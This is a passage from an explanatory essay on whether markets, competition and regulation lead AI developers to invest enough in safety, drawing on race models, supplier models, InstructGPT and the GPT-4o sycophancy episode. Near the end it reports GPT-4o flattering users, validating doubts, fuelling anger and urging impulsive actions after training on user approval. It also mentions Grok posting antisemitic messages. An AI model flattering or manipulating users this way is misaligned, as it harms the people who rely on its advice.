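A company also discounts losses far in the future. At 10% a year, a bill for $1 billion due in ten years counts as about $386 million today. If the chance that anyone will trace the harm to the company is only one in three, the expected bill falls to about $129 million. The company in the first example spent $21.6 million on safety because it faced an immediate and certain bill of $1 billion. With the smaller expected bill, it would spend $1.3 million, and the risk would be 8.8% instead of 3.2%.

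It is reasonable for society to discount future harms somewhat too, since money spent on safety today could have done good elsewhere. But society has no reason to care less about a harm because the company responsible is unlikely to be caught. Executives may discount future harms even more steeply than their companies do if they expect to leave before the company has to pay for them.

Harm from AI is hard to trace. Axios notes that responsibility for an agent's actions can fall on the developer, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user, which complicates even the seemingly simple fitness-class case. Someone who lost a job because a model had subtly distorted a reference might never learn that a model was involved. Even a victim who knew would have trouble showing which design choice was at fault, because the company holds most of the evidence.

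Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers' lack of openness makes it hard to establish who is liable when harm occurs. This can give developers a perverse incentive to keep poor records. A test that reveals a danger helps the company fix it, but may also help a future claimant prove that the company knew about the danger.

### Legible and illegible problems

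Even a company that had to pay for all the harm would invest too little if it underestimated the danger. Suppose the company in the first example bears the whole $10 billion alone. If it believes the chance of the accident is 0.1% when it is really 10%, it will calculate from the formula that it should spend nothing.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, divides safety problems into legible ones, which are obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers, and illegible ones, which are obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree and uses two categories for simplicity.

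When a chatbot invents a refund policy, anyone can read the false promise, and a manager can estimate what it will cost. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of less obvious problems, includes the danger that AI systems helping with safety research will lack the philosophical competence for it and make catastrophic mistakes. It would be hard to show this danger in a test result or a customer complaint, or to explain to a board why it should delay a profitable product.

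Legible problems are therefore the ones that would stop a release. Leaders who go ahead despite a visible danger can expect to lose customers, face lawsuits and be blamed for ignoring a warning. If the problem is illegible, they may sincerely believe the model is ready. Commercial incentives strengthen this bias toward legible problems, since customers and investors can only reward a company for solving problems they have heard of.

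Dai goes further, arguing that work on highly legible problems, those that decision-makers readily understand, can do little good or even harm. Suppose a powerful model has one problem that its developer's board understands and another that it does not. The board waits until its researchers have solved the first, then releases the model with the second unsolved. If the first problem had taken longer to solve, the researchers would have had more time to find and fix the second. Dai also considers making a hidden problem legible almost as valuable as solving it. If Dai is right, a developer that spends generously on the safety work its customers want could bring a catastrophe closer.

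One objection, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to work on the visible problems first. If they cannot align today's models, they are unlikely to align much more capable ones, so commercially useful work may build the knowledge and skills that the harder problems require. Dai answers that there may be problems that are even less visible, and that are safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter on the post raised a different concern, that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

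Several other readers doubted that leaders would stop even for a problem that was easy to understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages. Anthropic, by contrast, was cautious over Mythos, where the danger was fairly easy to demonstrate.

This disagreement affects both Dai's argument and the commercial case. If leaders release models despite problems they can see, fixing those problems does not hasten the release, and Dai's objection to the work is much weaker. But it would also mean that visibly unsafe models can still find buyers.

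## The view that competition lowers safety

A company with no rivals could still spend too little on safety, because it bears only part of any harm it causes. Some researchers make the stronger claim that competition leads developers to drop safety work they would otherwise have done. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this might happen. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, and the others feel pressure to match it. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions stay roughly the same.

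Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team he helped to lead, but he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". According to Lawfare, the team ceased to exist almost as soon as its leaders left. Leike was in a good position to know what the team lacked. But a company without competitors might also have preferred products to research, so his statement is better evidence that products took priority over safety work than that competition was the cause.

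A broader argument is that only companies that maximise profit can keep developing the most capable models. This work takes enormous sums, which come mostly from technology companies and investors who expect a return. They have little reason to fund a developer that might shelve a finished model for the public's sake when a rival would release it. Even a developer founded to make AI safe must then behave like the others or lose its funding. Supporters of this argument point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but soon reinstated him after Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power.

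No developer can ignore profit for long, but a profitable company may still have some room for caution. Anthropic held back its Mythos models and was still able to plan a share sale. People who argue that competition lowers safety also accept that a safe and reliable model is often the best product to sell. They expect safety and profit to conflict mainly when being first is worth a great deal.

### A race between two teams

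Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of such a conflict. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.
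4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is low, the teams are close in ability and a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

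Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both begin with complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 wins about one percentage point more often, which is worth about 0.01 because its AI will almost certainly work. It also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains more than it loses by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so.

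As both teams cut further, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from another small cut has fallen to 0.005, which equals the expected loss from the added risk of disaster. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. A team with no rivals would have chosen complete safety.

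When nobody knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team then has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it loses less by making its AI more dangerous. Enmity affects safety as much as the number of teams does, and if *e* were 0.5, the two teams in the example would both choose complete safety.

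The model also gives a surprising result about information. The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 1.

| Teams and importance of skill | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

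When the teams know everything about each other, the most capable one always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions and still have some chance of building an AI that works. Close races are therefore very dangerous, and teams that know nothing cannot tell when a race is close.

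Adding teams to the race can make a disaster less likely. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

### What the result depends on

In the model, only the first AI counts. Real markets often have room for a second or third company, and latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, acknowledges that being first may bring little or no advantage in AI, which would make a race to the bottom less likely. It adds that the race may have no end point, though companies could still hurry to stay ahead.

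In the model, safety work also only slows a team down, because there are no customers who might choose a safer product. This is more realistic for a three-month search for deception that no customer has asked for, the sort of work that competition is most likely to cut, than for training on human feedback, which made AI systems more useful as well as easier to steer.

The third assumption is that a disaster hits everyone, so a team that drops out of the race gets no protection from a reckless winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning in a model that also assumes the winner takes everything. If a rival will launch an equally dangerous system anyway, a company faces the same risk of disaster whether it launches or waits, so only the prize affects its decision. This holds fully only if the company's own launch adds nothing to the danger. The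 reasoning also applies poorly to ordinary failures such as a false promise of a refund, which mostly hurt the company responsible and its customers.

### Newer models and an experiment

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer,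 because they spend part of the extra resources on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power they devote to making AI models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

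The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Because Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that the developers choose to race at that speed, the model cannot be evidence that competition is strong.

It is more useful for separating the danger caused by rivalry from the danger caused by each developer bearing only part of the risk it creates. Removing rivalry first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the other cause closes less, and the average of the two is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average is 44%. Rivalry matters in both cases, but how much depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

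In Gan's model, competition lowers safety by speeding up development. The developers always spend 5% of their computing power on safety, but racing gives their researchers less time to learn before more capable models arrive. Raising that share to 25% for every developer, without slowing them down, reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. By this reasoning, a developer could maintain its safety budget despite competition and still end up much less safe.

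*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing companies release too early when being first brings an advantage, especially if their systems rely on similar technology. They may also wait too long, so that rivals make the first mistakes. However, Tsoy finds that competition among deployers can increase their investment in safety.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or drew. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

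The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. An unplanned analysis showed that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

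The first of these patterns fits the idea that rivals match each other's cuts to safety. But every player had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster in the race models hurts everyone. And people playing a short game for small sums may behave differently from a company with lawyers and a board.

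### When developers can afford to be careful

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* begins with the commercial case for caution. Developing AI responsibly benefits a company when buyers can tell how safe its product is, prefer safer products, and expect to deal with the company again.

Besides buyers' lack of information and the harm to outsiders, the paper gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so developers may not know how safe their own models are, and regulators may not either. AI is also hard to regulate well, because good rules require a detailed understanding of the technology and developers can move to another country. And if progress came in a sudden leap, one developer might get so far ahead that customers could no longer discipline it and courts would be too slow to do so.

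Competition can further weaken the incentive to invest in safety, but it does not always do so. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market quickly, yet the paper observes that they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most likely explanation it offers is that regulation, liability and buyers already make selling unsafe drugs expensive. If so, the cost of carelessness matters more for safety than the intensity of competition.

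The paper describes the problem as a game in which each of two developers can be careful or careless. The table uses invented payoffs, in millions of dollars, to show how a penalty changes the developers' choices.

| This developer | Its rival | Payoff without a penalty | Payoff with a $30 million penalty for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 80 | 80 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 0 |
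| Careless | Careful | 100 | 70 |
| Careless | Careless | 40 | 10 |

Without the penalty, a developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both end up with $40 million when they could have had $80 million if both had been careful. With the penalty, a developer does better to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If loyal customers also guaranteed a careful developer $5 million when its rival was careless, that threshold would fall to a little over 33%.

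The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely, all of which appear in this example: each developer trusts the other to be careful, expects a high payoff if both are careful, loses little if it alone is careful, gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and does badly if both are careless. Repeated dealings also help, because a developer can respond later to a rival's carelessness. Voluntary schemes in other industries have had mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties.

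In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together, and other leaders of AI companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies that care only about profit could slow down together without government help. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more capable system gets too far ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

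When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, the companies can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. This qualifies the claim that a shared disaster doesn't affect a company's decisions, because one company's restraint reduces the danger for both if it leads the other to hold back too.

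Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that can hide new capabilities until release can build larger leads before rivals react, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns about its rival may discover that the race is close but cannot use that knowledge to enforce a bargain. Real developers release AI models repeatedly and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies to them better. But their model treats progress in safety research as fixed, so it cannot show whether competition would reduce spending on that research.

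### A race to the top

Competition might instead raise safety through what Dario Amodei has called a "race to the top", in which one careful developer leads others to improve. This idea was part of Anthropic's reasoning for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic hoped that publishing the policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones. In a stronger version of the idea, rivals have to follow because customers, staff or the public come to expect what the first developer offers.

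GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, in September 2023, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The order of events fits the claim, but the other companies may have been responding to something else. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post on the company's strategy, suggests that some of the similarity may come from regulatory pressure that large developers share, which makes the claim hard to disprove. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, many of the companies also signed commitments that required such a policy.

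Several kinds of evidence could separate copying from parallel responses to the same regulators. If rivals adopted unusual details of Anthropic's policy that no government had asked for, they probably copied them. Copying driven by competition should also appear mainly among companies that compete with Anthropic for customers but answer to different governments, whereas a response to regulators should appear mainly among companies that answer to the same governments but sell to different customers. Internal records showing that a rival changed its safeguards after losing a contract or a researcher to Anthropic could be even better evidence.

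Even clear proof that a rival copied a policy would not show that market pressure was the reason, because the rival might have copied it for convenience. The rival might also have published a similar document without doing similar safety work.

The race models support a more limited version of the idea. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it and not because they copy its methods. Gan also finds that rivals slow down, but only partly, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers.

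Anthropic's influence on other developers could also lower safety. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do so while the law stays the same, that would be fairly good evidence that developers copy Anthropic.

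## What an economic model of AI suppliers predicts

In the race models, developers alone decide how safe their AI will be. But a deployer can train a model further before its customers use it, and each company's spending on safety affects how much the other wants to spend. Tsoy models this relationship with one developer and several competing deployers, such as the travel agencies, and assumes that they all care only about profit. In this model, competition leads the deployers to spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole, while the developer may spend too little.

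### The order of moves

The model has four stages:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. The developer bargains with each deployer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety work to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

At each stage, companies take into account how the others will respond later. In the last stage, each deployer decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it. A number between 0 and 1, called substitutability, measures how easily customers would replace one deployer's product with another's.

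Tsoy measures investment in safety by the amount of training data. If the developer uses *n* batches of safety data and a deployer adds *k* batches of its own, the deployer's product has a safety level of

*S* = *k* + *n*ʳ

The exponent *r* lies between 0 and 1 and measures transferability, or how well the developer's general data suit the deployer's task. If *r* is 0.5 and the deployer is a travel agency, 16 batches of the developer's data are as useful as four of the agency's own, because the agency's data contain the questions its customers ask.

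Each unit that the deployer sells then costs it

*a* + *b*/*S*ᵝ

Here *a* is the cost of production and of the accidents that would remain after perfect training. The second term is the cost of the accidents that more training could prevent. The exponent *β* measures how easily the model learns. If *β* is 1, doubling the safety level halves this second cost. If *β* is 0.5, the safety level must quadruple to halve it. Gordon and Loeb used the same kind of formula for data breaches but took the size of the loss as given, whereas in this model the loss depends on competition.

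### How much a deployer adds

Let *λ* be the price of a batch of data, and let *A* be the profit a deployer loses for each unit by which its costs rise. The deployer chooses *k* to minimise *Ab*/*S*ᵝ + *λk*, its losses from preventable accidents plus its spending on data. It therefore aims for a target level of

*T* = (*βAb*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

It buys *T* − *n*ʳ batches, or none if the developer's work already reaches the target.

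Suppose *β* is 1, a batch costs $10,000, and preventable accidents would cost a deployer $1 million if nobody did any extra safety training (a safety level of 1). The target safety level is then √(1,000,000/10,000) = 10. The tenth batch saves the deployer about $11,000, but an eleventh would save only about $9,000, so the deployer stops at ten.

If the developer's safety work is worth four batches to the deployer, the deployer adds six, and if it is worth eight, the deployer adds two. The final safety level is 10 in both cases. The deployer adds less when the developer has done more because the earliest batches prevent the most accidents, so further batches bring it less benefit. Extra work by the developer makes the product safer only once the developer's total work is worth more than ten batches.

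### Why competing deployers can overspend

A safer chatbot lowers a deployer's costs, so the deployer can sell more at a lower price and take customers from its rivals. With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, an improvement that earns one deployer $110 costs the other four a combined $80, so the industry gains only $30. Consumers gain $63 from lower prices and larger purchases, so market welfare (company profits plus consumers' gains) rises by $93.

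The deployer considers only its own gain of $110. When *β* is 1, the target safety level is proportional to the square root of the gain. Competing deployers therefore aim for √(110/30), or about 1.9, times the safety level that would maximise industry profit, and √(110/93), or about 1.09, times the level that would be best for market welfare. If learning were harder and *β* were 0.34, the ratios would be about 2.6 and 1.13.

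This result fits the view that unsafe AI does not sell, because the pressure to be careful comes from competition for customers. But the model does not test that view, since Tsoy assumes that accidents cost deployers money, through lost reputation or penalties, and then works out how deployers respond.

The number of deployers affects the result in two ways. The table keeps substitutability at 0.8 and all other conditions as in the example.

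| Number of deployers | Level they aim for | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

As the number of deployers grows, their chatbots become less safe, even though safety rises relative to the level that would be best for market welfare. Each deployer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a safer chatbot, so it buys less training. This gives some support to the view that competition lowers safety, though the cause is smaller sales rather than a race to release first. It also makes the relative increase less reassuring, since customers get a safer product from two deployers that spend too little by the measure of market welfare than from ten that spend too much.

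The decline eventually stops. The developer's data help every deployer at once, so the developer gains more from investing when it has more customers. In the example, once there are about ten deployers, the developer does all the safety work, and the safety level rises slowly as more join.

### Why the developer can underspend

The developer earns money from safety only through its share of what a safer model saves the deployer. That share is half if the two sides have equal bargaining power and the deployer pays a fixed subscription. But the developer pays the whole cost of its own safety work, so it invests too little.

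To continue the example, suppose the developer's data costs $3,125 a batch, transferability is 0.5, and the five deployers still aim for a safety level of 10. The developer's figures include one batch for the safety the model already has.

| | Developer's own choice | Best for industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety data, in batches | 16 | 64 |
| Worth to each deployer, in batches | 4 | 8 |
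| Batches each deployer adds | 6 | 2 |
| Final safety level | 10 | 10 |
| Total spending on safety | $346,875 | $296,875 |

When the developer's bargaining power, *φ*, is 0.5 and *r* is also 0.5, the developer chooses a quarter of the investment level that would be best for the industry. The general formula for this fraction is *φ*^(1/(1 − *r*)), which applies only while the deployers are also investing.

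Under that condition, the developer's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe. Five deployers each pay for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. Together, they would be willing to pay the developer to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, and only after the developer has invested.

Many developers charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, instead of a fixed subscription. This makes the shortfall worse because it raises the deployer's cost on every sale, so the deployer sells less. In the example, each dollar of fees reduces the deployer's profit by $1.41. The deployer therefore agrees to pay less, and the developer's level falls from a quarter of the industry optimum to about an eighth.

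The model also implies a problem with relying on the market. As long as deployers are investing too, the developer's spending depends on how much its work saves them in training data, not on how much accidents cost. If accidents became twice as expensive, deployers would invest more, but the developer's spending would not change.

The developer's choice affects final safety when its data are so cheap that the deployers add nothing. In the example with subscription fees, the product would then be about 16% less safe than market welfare requires, though at least as safe as the industry would want. This is the model's clearest support for the view that markets underspend on safety.

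### Standards, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also examines several ways in which a government could change these decisions. The table applies them to the same five deployers.

| Policy | Developer's data | Each deployer adds | Final safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Deployed product must reach a level of 15 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| Developer must use at least 64 batches | 64 | 2 | 10 |
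| Fines double the cost of preventable accidents | 16 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| Subsidy halves the price of deployers' data | 4 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| Subsidy halves the price of the developer's data | 64 | 2 | 10 |

A minimum standard for the deployed product has no effect if it is below the level deployers already choose. A standard above that level works but costs deployers money, and a very strict one could lead them to stop using the model.

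A standard for the developer shifts work from the deployers to the developer. Requiring 64 batches leaves the final product as safe as before, but the deployers together gain $100,000 while the developer loses $50,000. Customers would get a safer product only if the standard exceeded 100 batches, which are worth ten to each deployer. If the standard were too strict, the developer might leave the market.

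Fines make deployers more careful but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies protect profits but cost public money. A subsidy to deployers also leads the developer to cut its own spending from 16 batches to 4, because the developer's work saves deployers less when their data are cheaper.

Making the developer liable may not increase safety. If a law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and neither investment nor profit changes. New liability gives the developer another reason to invest, but it also makes the business less profitable, which can reduce investment. New liability increases safety overall if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers.

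These results give some support to the view that regulation can close the gap. But they also mean that a costly rule could quadruple the developer's safety spending without any improvement for customers.

### What the model leaves out

Market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, which is the most serious omission for the commercial case. An appendix adds this harm, and a fairly small amount reverses the result for deployers. In the example with five deployers, suppose that training could prevent all of this harm. Deployers then spend too little instead of too much if consumers' uncompensated losses exceed about 22 cents for every dollar that a preventable accident costs the deployer. If consumers lose as much as the deployer, deployers reach only about 80% of the best level. If consumers lose twice as much, the minimum standard of 15 in the table would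 be about right.

In a case like that of Air Canada's chatbot, the uncompensated part could easily exceed 22%. A customer who spends hours on the phone and then accepts a small coupon may well bear more of the loss than the airline does. Harm to third parties would also add to the uncompensated part.

However, counting more harm does not always justify spending more on safety. A safer model is cheaper to use, so deployers sell more of it. If training can prevent only a small part of the harm, the extra sales may cause more accidents than the training prevents.

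Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, modeling only smaller errors that become rarer in a regular way as training data increase. Nobody can collect examples of a disaster that has never happened, the way a deployer can collect wrong answers about refunds and learn from them. The model therefore does not address the argument that companies ignore losses larger than they could pay.

The main analysis has only one developer, so rivalry between developers cannot affect safety work. According to an appendix, several developers would invest the same amounts but charge lower fees, provided that deployers found it difficult to switch between them. If switching were easy, price competition would eventually drive the developers out of business. This argument about price competition is reasonable, but it does not rebut the race models, because no developer in this model gains by cutting safety work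 to release sooner.

Other assumptions make the exact numbers less reliable than the general pattern. In the model, deployers are identical, and AI changes their costs too little to drive any out of the market. Regulators enforce every rule perfectly, with fines so large that nobody breaks one. Tsoy proves the results mathematically but does not test them on real companies.

### When a weak rule backfires

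In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never make the product less safe, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak standards can. In the simplest version of its model, one developer makes the AI safer and one deployer then makes it safer still. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, and each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

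Suppose a developer and a deployer share revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, slightly below its existing level. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the law requires the deployer to meet the minimum even if it must do so alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the deployer's falls to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

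The damage can be larger, because in this example any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum itself. A rule requiring 0.38 would reduce safety by 24%. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer carries on as before, because it would lose too much revenue by making the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will lower safety however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

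The two models produce different results mainly because deployers respond differently when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, deployers do more to compensate even without a law, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to do less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer always adds the same amount, and only the rule makes it do more. The companies in that model also agree on how to split revenue before the developer invests, so the developer does not have to accept a lower fee for doing less.

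Which model is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of safety work. A travel agency can use its own data to correct bad advice about refunds, but it would find it much harder to make up for a developer's failure to check whether its model deceives people. A rule that applied only to deployers would make the companies least able to do that kind of work responsible for it.

Laufer and colleagues also find that well-placed regulation can benefit everyone in the model. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer to raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this outcome without a law, but neither could trust the other to do its part. This might explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

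The model assumes that safer AI earns more money, yet the companies still spend too little on safety because each receives only part of the revenue from its work. This also counts against the view that commercial incentives are enough. A rule for both companies solves the problem in the model, which again supports the view that regulation can help.

### When new companies can be less careful

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies competition between developers, which Tsoy mostly leaves aside. An established developer faces a newcomer, and each divides its training data between making its model perform well and making it safe. Customers choose the model that performs better. Both developers must meet a minimum level of safety to protect their reputations, but the established developer must meet a higher level because the public and regulators watch it more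 closely.

The newcomer can therefore use more of its data to improve performance. When both developers have little data, the newcomer needs about as much as the established developer to match its performance. Within a middle range, if the established developer's data grow sixteenfold, the newcomer's data need to grow only about eightfold to keep up. Beyond that range, more data barely help the established developer, because its safety requirement limits its performance. The newcomer could therefore match that performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established developer had an unlimited amount.

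This supports the view that competition lowers safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can make the market more competitive but also lead to a "race to the bottom for safety". But much of this result follows from their model's assumptions that customers never pay extra for safety and that safety training makes an AI system perform worse. In Tsoy's model, more safety training does not make the system less useful. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as safety and performance coincide more closely. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model also does not show whether a careless newcomer would survive once it grew large enough to attract the same scrutiny.

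A regulator could hold newcomers to nearly the same standard, but then fewer of them could compete. With a learning rate taken from studies of language models, halving the performance advantage a newcomer gets from laxer standards would multiply the data it needs by about eight or more.

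## Which safety work customers pay for

Some safety work makes an AI system so much more useful that customers pay for it without thinking about safety, while other safety work stops the system from doing what a customer wants.

### When human feedback beat size

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in March 2022, is the historical case that most favours the commercial view. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it further in three steps:

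1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The first model practised on about 31,000 prompts, and training made it more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly.

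For the main test, the researchers took prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and asked contractors to judge the models' answers. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 received a few worked examples with the prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

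InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) in tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the text. The final training of its largest version took less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

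The method at first lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop known as an alignment tax. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data removed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

The gains in preventing harm were much narrower. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted. They thought their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Following instructions more reliably would also have made InstructGPT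 more useful to fraudsters.

The judges were OpenAI's paid contractors, not customers choosing what to buy. But rival developers later adopted the method, which suggests they expected customers to agree with the judges.

### The update that users liked

Three years later, training on people's approval contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

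Before the release, most of the evidence favoured the update. Automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. In training, OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

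Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good results and users' approval, and it released the update because users liked it.

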